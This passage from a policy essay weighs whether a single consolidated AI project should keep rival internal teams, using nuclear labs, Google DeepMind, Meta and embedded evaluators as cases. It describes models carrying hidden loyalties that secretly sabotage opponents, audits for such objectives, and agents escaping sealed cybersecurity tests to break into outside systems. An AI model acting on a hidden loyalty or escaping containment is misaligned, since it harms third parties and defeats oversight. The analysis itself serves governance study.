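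Since then, the government has put one laboratory in charge of each warhead. By 2026 Livermore was leading the W80-4 for a cruise missile and the W87-1 for a land-based missile, while Los Alamos was leading the W93 for submarines. None of the three appears to have gone through a full competition with rival prototypes. Dividing the work keeps both laboratories employed and lets each review the other's work, but it leaves the country with only one candidate design for each warhead.

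Review probably lasted because officials still needed it for the yearly assessments of the warheads, while they had no similar yearly need for a new design. Reviews also don't require a prototype, and no team loses.

Sandia, a third laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of warheads, fits this explanation. Its engineers can still test most of what they make. The National Academies found that Los Alamos and Livermore relied on deep reviews by true competitors, whereas Sandia's reviews focused more on controlling costs and reducing the number of expensive tests. An AI project without decisive tests would therefore have a strong reason to keep its auditors, even after closing its second team of builders. But people learn to criticise designs partly by making them, so the audits might get worse once the auditors had not recently built a frontier model.

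### Time: Google pools its chips

Google had two large AI laboratories for nine years. It started Google Brain in California in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. Nobody had planned them as rival teams, but The Next Web reported that a rivalry developed. Their cultures also differed. *Google*, in the newsletter 94040, quotes a former senior engineer who said that Jeff Dean, who oversaw Brain, "let people do their thing", while Demis Hassabis's DeepMind was like an army under one general. The two laboratories produced much of the basis for today's AI, including the transformer, the design behind most language models.

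After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red". In April 2023 it merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind under Hassabis. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis told staff that they needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023).

Computing power was another major reason for the merger. Both laboratories were already building large general-purpose models. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* transcribes a 2026 conversation in which Dean recalled writing a half-page memo arguing that it was silly to split their best ideas and their chips between teams that barely worked together. He had earlier told Fortune (2024) that pooling the chips let Google train one large model, Gemini, instead of running several smaller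 efforts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, describes an interview in which Hassabis said that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects.

Yet Google had more chips than almost anyone. Sifted reported in 2023 that the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Google the most compute-rich company in the world and expected it to have five times OpenAI's computing power by the end of the year. A consolidated project with even more chips could easily reach the same conclusion as Google, because one team could train a bigger model with all of the project's chips than with half, however many there are.

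In Nelson's theory, urgency is a reason to run parallel teams, but Google merged its two laboratories partly because of urgency. Groves could build another uranium plant by spending more money. Google couldn't quickly buy a second set of chips, so any chips one laboratory used were unavailable to the other. An AI project in a race would be closer to Google's position than to Groves's, since splitting its chips equally between teams could delay each one by most of a year.

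### What the merger gained and lost

The merger's leaders think it worked. In the 2026 conversation, Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, said a unified team was much better than five small ones. Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in November 2025 and prompted OpenAI to declare a code red of its own. But Shazeer and Dean were judging their own project in a conversation hosted by a colleague, and nobody knows how well two separate laboratories would have done.

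Google soon lost its lead. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines by August 2026 and that Google's models lagged well behind on coding. A Google engineer told her that the company had been preoccupied with defending its search business and beating OpenAI at chat while rivals worked on coding. A DeepMind employee gave a similar account in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Google acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding, but disputed that low morale explained its models' shortcomings.

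*Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) cites two people who said that a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many leaders had left coding with too few resources. Even after the chips were pooled, the argument over who should get them continued inside the merged team.

A second laboratory with its own chips might have concentrated on coding, or it might have copied Gemini. Google still had two laboratories when OpenAI beat both to a popular chatbot, so having two did not guarantee that either would choose the right project.

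The merger also left less room for research that wasn't aimed at a product. One former engineer told Fortune (2026) that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control and became chairman, and several senior researchers left, including Dean. Cai reports that some of the departing leaders had given their staff unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those projects, though it told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

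### Agreement at the top

Before that reshuffle, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had been urging important AI staff to go all in on Gemini, according to Cai. Leaders who are that confident in one approach will tend to undervalue a second. If the main method has probability p of working and an independent second method has probability q, the second method raises the chance that at least one works by

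(1 − p) × q.

Suppose the second team has a 20% chance of succeeding if the main method fails. A director who gives the main method a 90% chance will expect the second team to add only 2 percentage points to the project's chance of success. If the main method's real chance is 60%, the second team adds 8 points, four times what the director expects. The director is therefore most likely to close the second team when overconfident about the main method, which is when the project most needs a second team.

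Meta's reorganisations show that a company can have several AI groups without having rival teams. According to Capital Brief, Meta had three main AI groups before June 2025, including its long-standing research laboratory, FAIR. That month Mark Zuckerberg put them all, along with a new laboratory for the next generation of models, into Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*). In August Wang split the organisation into four groups, a change The Information counted as Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months.

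Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* explains that TBD Lab would train the largest models, another group would put AI into products, and a third would run the chips and data centres. Wang wrote in a memo quoted by TechYes that FAIR would become "an innovation engine" and that TBD Lab would use many of FAIR's ideas in larger training runs. FAIR could still propose a different method, but TBD Lab would decide whether to try it at scale.

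That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and other established AI teams while TBD Lab kept hiring. Wang wrote that the cuts would "reduce the number of conversations required to make decisions", according to Briefly's *Meta Restructures AI Division, Cuts 600 Jobs While Expanding TBD Lab*. Yann LeCun, FAIR's chief scientist, who doubted that language models could reach human-level intelligence, left soon afterwards to found a company based on a different approach.

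In 2026 Meta set up another engineering organisation, which reported to its chief technology officer and not to Wang. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division* reports that its job was to supply data, tools and evaluations for improving Meta's models, which suggests it was not a second team building a rival model. That April, Meta released Muse Spark, its first model since the overhaul (Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026)). The concentrated effort did produce a model, but we can't tell from this what FAIR could have built with the same chips.

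### What could protect a second team?

At Google and Meta, a chief executive could merge laboratories or change their purpose by announcing it to staff. A consolidated project would need protections that its director can't remove so easily. Each of the five protections in the table has some support from a real case and at least one obvious loophole.

| Protection | Case that supports it | How leaders could get round it |
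| --- | --- | --- |
| Charter in law | The laboratories still carry out the yearly warhead assessments that the law requires | Keep the team but give it minor work |
| Separate budget line | The Navy's own budget kept Abelson's thermal diffusion work alive | Pay the salaries but withhold chips and good staff |
| Guaranteed share of computing power | Competition for chips helped to end the separation of Brain and DeepMind | Deliver the chips late, or supply old ones |
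| Separate host institution | Livermore had its own site, director and staff when Galvin's group wanted to move its weapons work | Leave the institution open but take away its task |
| Patron outside the project | The Air Force helped to create Livermore over the AEC's objections | Keep the patron uninformed, or meet its needs another way |

A charter works best if it requires the team to produce something by a set date. Officials could honour a general promise to preserve design skills while ordering no new designs, but a missing yearly assessment would be obvious. An AI charter could bar the project from deploying a new frontier model until the second team had delivered its own written assessment. The legislature could still repeal the charter, but it would have to do so openly.

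A separate budget line lets a rival team pay salaries and run small experiments. The team still can't train a second frontier model if the project controls all the chips and there are none to buy. A separate budget also doesn't stop a director from moving the team's best researchers to the main effort, so it should come with a rule that they can't be reassigned against their will.

A second team of builders needs a share of computing power more than any other protection, but OpenAI's experience shows how weak a promise of computing power can be. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. It broke up the team in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. A project should assign the second team specific machines and let that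 team control access to them, because a director can more easily evade a promised percentage by disputing the total or repeatedly postponing delivery.

DeepMind lost its independence even though it was a separate institution with its own name and London offices. Google owned it and supplied its chips. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) reported that DeepMind's founders had sought a more independent legal structure, and that Hassabis told staff in 2021 that the negotiations were over. Livermore also had an owner, but it survived. Unlike DeepMind, it had political supporters whom its owner could not overrule.

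An outside patron therefore has the best record of the five, since patrons were also the reason Livermore opened and thermal diffusion was available in 1944. But patrons have their own interests. They may defend a bad programme because it provides local jobs, or want a system for their own use and care little whether it differs from the main team's. In a government project, every department that might be a patron could also answer to the president who wants to close the second team. A legislature or an allied government would be harder to overrule. In MacAskill's international project, for instance, closing the second team could be one of the major decisions that need approval from two-thirds of the founding members.

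A reserved set of chips would let the rival team do its work, and a powerful patron would object if the director took the chips away. Even then, the team might survive without producing the alternative it was meant to provide. Livermore kept its site, budget and supporters after 1992, but it no longer built rival warheads because nobody ordered any. To prevent that, the project would have to order a complete second model at regular intervals, as the National Academies committee proposed for warheads, even when its leaders don't expect to use it.

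## Can rival teams inside one project replace independent developers?

A second team with a legal charter, its own chips and a powerful patron would have much of what a separate company has, but it wouldn't have its own owners. A company's owners can keep funding a method that every rival has rejected, for as long as their money lasts. The company can also hire whom it likes, sell to its own customers and defend itself in court.

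When a company rejects an idea, its proponents can leave and look for another backer. Ilya Sutskever left his post as OpenAI's chief scientist and founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, which raised $1 billion within four months (Singh, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). A researcher in a consolidated project could also resign, but if the project controlled all the large stocks of chips, no other backer could offer enough chips to train a frontier model.

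Outsiders can also sue a developer that is a separate legal entity. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). A state would find it much harder to sue a federal project, because the federal government is generally immune from lawsuits it hasn't agreed to.

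The freedom to carry on after a refusal can be good or bad, depending on what the developer wants to do. Suppose a single office has a 20% chance of funding a useful but unusual method. If five independent funders each have the same chance, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them funds it. Similarly, if a single authority has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous training run, and five independent developers each have the same chance, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them makes that mistake. Ideally, many people could start cheap research, but one authority could stop dangerous training.

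### Power and hidden loyalties

Hadshar and Davidson argue in a Forethought article that a single project would have far more power than any one of several competing developers. It would have more resources, and fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would face no competitive pressure to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would probably have worse AI. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can supervise one project more closely than five. At the extreme, they fear that a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country.

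A hidden loyalty, where a model appears to serve everybody but secretly favours a particular person or group, would make this easier. For example, a model that helps manage an army's supplies might work normally for years, then hold back fuel from units that oppose the person it secretly serves. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project could probably install such a loyalty with less risk of discovery, because fewer independent experts could find it.

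Internal teams would have a big advantage over rival companies in looking for a hidden objective, because they would have access to the model's weights and training data, which rival companies rarely get. Every successful team in Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment had access to both.

But the internal auditors' advantage over a rival company depends on who installed the secret loyalty. To use invented figures, suppose internal auditors would find it 80% of the time and a rival company only 30% of the time. If a rogue engineer installed it and the director wants to know, the internal auditors are much more useful. If the director ordered it and suppresses nine out of ten of their reports, the public learns of it from them only 8% of the time, while the rival company can publish whatever it finds. A director could order the same loyalty in both teams' models and then choose who audits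 them. Having two teams would still help a little, since more people would have to keep the secret.

Hadshar and Davidson discuss several ways to limit a single project, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, publishing its analyses of risk, or banning it from lobbying and buying media companies. They object that such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. The same applies to rival teams, which exist only as long as someone in authority wants them or can't get rid of them. Competition isn't a dependable check either, since companies can merge, go bankrupt or weaken their promises, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, but they call this very uncertain.

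Whether a government or a company should own the project is a separate question. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a scenario in which the first AGI project becomes so capable that it effectively governs the world. A company would be easier to stop, because its government could monitor it and take it over by force, while a government-led project would have no such authority above it. The note still favors a government-led project in this scenario, because company boards were never designed to hold political power and a privately built AGI might answer only to a chief executive. It also favors a project led by several democracies over one led by a single democracy, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.

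An international project could apply that idea to its rival teams. If the second team worked in another member country, on chips there, that country's government could refuse an order to close it. This would protect the team better than a promise from the director, although foreign governments could pressure the host country.

### The case for one project

Security is one of the strongest arguments for merging. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them and probably the government's best protection. That would make it harder for spies to steal a model's weights and run the model themselves.

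Hadshar and Davidson accept that stealing from one project would probably be harder, but they expect attackers to put in more effort and start sooner. They also think the government could protect separate companies or make them protect themselves. A very large project might be easier to get into, because every extra building and employee gives an attacker another way in.

Rival teams would reduce the security benefit of a single project. A thief would have two complete frontier models to target, and stealing either may be enough. If each has an independent 10% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least one is 19%.

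A merger would also pool chips and reduce racing between companies, though internal teams could still race. Pooling chips could give the project a larger lead over China, and so more time to pause at a dangerous stage. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit is less certain, because China might merge its own developers in response, the larger organisation might be slower, and it would be hard to pause a project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China.

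The best reason to merge may be that the director of a single project could order everyone to pause on the same day. Separate companies have trouble arranging a joint slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, but warned that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he wanted the US government to exempt such talks from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Anthropic committed unilaterally to outside scrutiny, but not to slowing down.

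A government could get most of this power without merging the developers. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring companies to get approval from a central body before they train a significantly more capable model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A regulator would act more slowly than a project's director and might miss a secret training run. But it wouldn't be building its own model, so it would have less reason to approve a dangerous one.

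### How different are independent developers?

Separate ownership offers little protection if all the owners rely on the same method. OpenAI and Anthropic have different owners but made similar mistakes. Amodei wrote that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Claude models, like OpenAI's agents, escaped cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed and broke into outside organisations' systems.

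Competition can make companies more alike. Amodei says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible. It would spread good safety methods along with their blind spots.

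The new independent laboratories, often called neolabs, might be a better source of variety. Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 founded in two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published code. Investors were apparently willing to fund research that might not earn anything for years.

The 29 laboratories raised an average of about $800 million each. Together they raised less than the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025, so most of them can't come close to training a frontier model. They are useful mainly as places to try ideas that larger developers have passed over. Singh also describes two organisations with unusual approaches to safety, without saying whether they are among the 29. Conjecture has worked on systems that reason in ways people can follow, and the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence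 looks for safety guarantees that people can analyse before a system is deployed.

Still, the 29 laboratories probably don't take 29 different approaches. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, two of the best-known neolabs, both have founders from OpenAI. Nvidia, which supplies much of the industry with chips, invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence. Shared backgrounds and a shared investor are a reason to check what each laboratory does before counting it as a separate hedge, though they don't prove that the laboratories use the same methods.

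A merger of the leading companies might leave the small laboratories open. They could keep doing small experiments, but a laboratory with a good result would need the project's permission and chips to try the idea at full scale. Today it can ask several large companies and many investors. The country would therefore lose fewer ideas than one might expect from the number 29, but it would lose most of the ways to turn a small success into a frontier system.

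### Arrangements between one project and many

Some proposals try to keep part of this independence while putting the most dangerous work under tighter control.

| Arrangement | Who can start work? | Who can stop it? | Who can expose a fault? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate companies | Any company that can raise the money | Each company for itself, or a government with the legal power | Rivals, customers, staff and courts, usually without the weights |
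| Rival teams in one project | Teams the director funds | The director, for every team | Other teams, with full access, if the director lets them report |
| One pretraining body | The body for base models, companies for later training | The body for base models, each company for its own product | The body and the companies that use its models |
| Bengio's network | Each laboratory, within common rules | Each laboratory, or the umbrella organisation if its rules allow | Other laboratories with similarly capable systems |
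| Embedded evaluators | The company | The company | The evaluators, within the agreed limits |

Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting a centralised project to pretraining and safety tests, and requiring it to share near-frontier models with private companies, which would train them further and compete to sell them. In a fuller version, Davidson imagines more than five such companies and a strict ban on the central body doing anything else, except the further training it needs for its safety tests and research. No Western company would race another to pretrain a larger model, and the central body couldn't use its monopoly to charge high prices or influence politics.

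This would preserve competition in products and in later training, but every product would inherit the base model's errors. It would do little to protect against a bad choice of pretraining method, since the companies couldn't try another one at full scale. A hidden loyalty introduced during pretraining could also reach every company. The companies would be more likely to find it if the body gave them the weights, but a spy would then have more places to steal the weights from. The body could reduce the shared errors by pretraining two different models, although one office would still choose both.

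In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies. They would develop AI that could defend people against "rogue" systems, meaning AI that pursues harmful goals. Governments would provide most of the money, but the laboratories would be independent of them. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and might pool chips and some of the funding.

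Bengio wanted to avoid a single point of failure. If one member country stopped being a democracy, or one laboratory accidentally created a rogue system, the other laboratories would have comparable systems to resist it. The laboratories would have to share their progress so that none of them got too far ahead. He expected a mixture of cooperation and mild competition to speed up research.

However, frequent sharing could make the laboratories' methods more alike, which would weaken the network as a hedge. Bengio would also keep much of the research secret, and every extra laboratory that holds the secrets makes them harder to protect. His defensive argument depends on good systems being able to contain a bad one. The network's clearest advantage over a consolidated project is political, because closing a laboratory in one country would not close the others.

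In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, with ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would be able to watch models during training and check whether the company kept its safety commitments, as well as testing finished models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that employee-level access had begun for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can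 publicly object to. Other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that the assessors could not read internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people,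 and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another of Apollo's terms, which bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This right is useful because readers will at least know that something is missing.

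Money can compromise evaluators too. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, though it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. In a consolidated project, a legislature or a group of member governments should fund the evaluators, and the director should not choose the evaluators.

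Even well-funded evaluators can examine only part of what a frontier developer does. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than people. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare the companies but might overlook the same fault at both. Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed barring embedded evaluators from working at two laboratories at once, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. That would protect trade secrets but make comparison harder.

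Evaluators can expose a fault but can't stop the company. The Decoder reported that Amodei proposed a government agency in June 2026 that could block or withdraw dangerous models. In a consolidated project run by the government, such an agency would need protection from the same leaders who wanted the model. Bad publicity would also put less pressure on the project, because users could not switch to a competitor.

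### Which purposes can internal teams serve?

Internal teams could check for accidental faults at least as well as separate companies do, and probably better, because they can have fuller access. But they can't be trusted to expose wrongdoing by the director who controls their jobs. The project would need embedded evaluators for that, with a right to report to someone outside the project.

Rival teams could replace independent developers as a hedge for any method the director considers plausible. They might do better, because the director could fund a method that no investor would. But they can't replace independent developers when the director wrongly rejects a method, because nobody else could then test it at full scale. The project could partly protect against such mistakes by letting small laboratories stay independent and having a second office, outside the director's control, lend them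 chips.

Mixed deployment is the most expensive of the three purposes to reproduce. If the project paid for separate pretraining and kept both systems in service, two systems from separate teams would protect users against accidental faults about as well as systems from two companies, but they would not protect anyone against a bad owner. A hospital that distrusts one company can buy from another, but it gains little by switching between two models if the same director can change both overnight.
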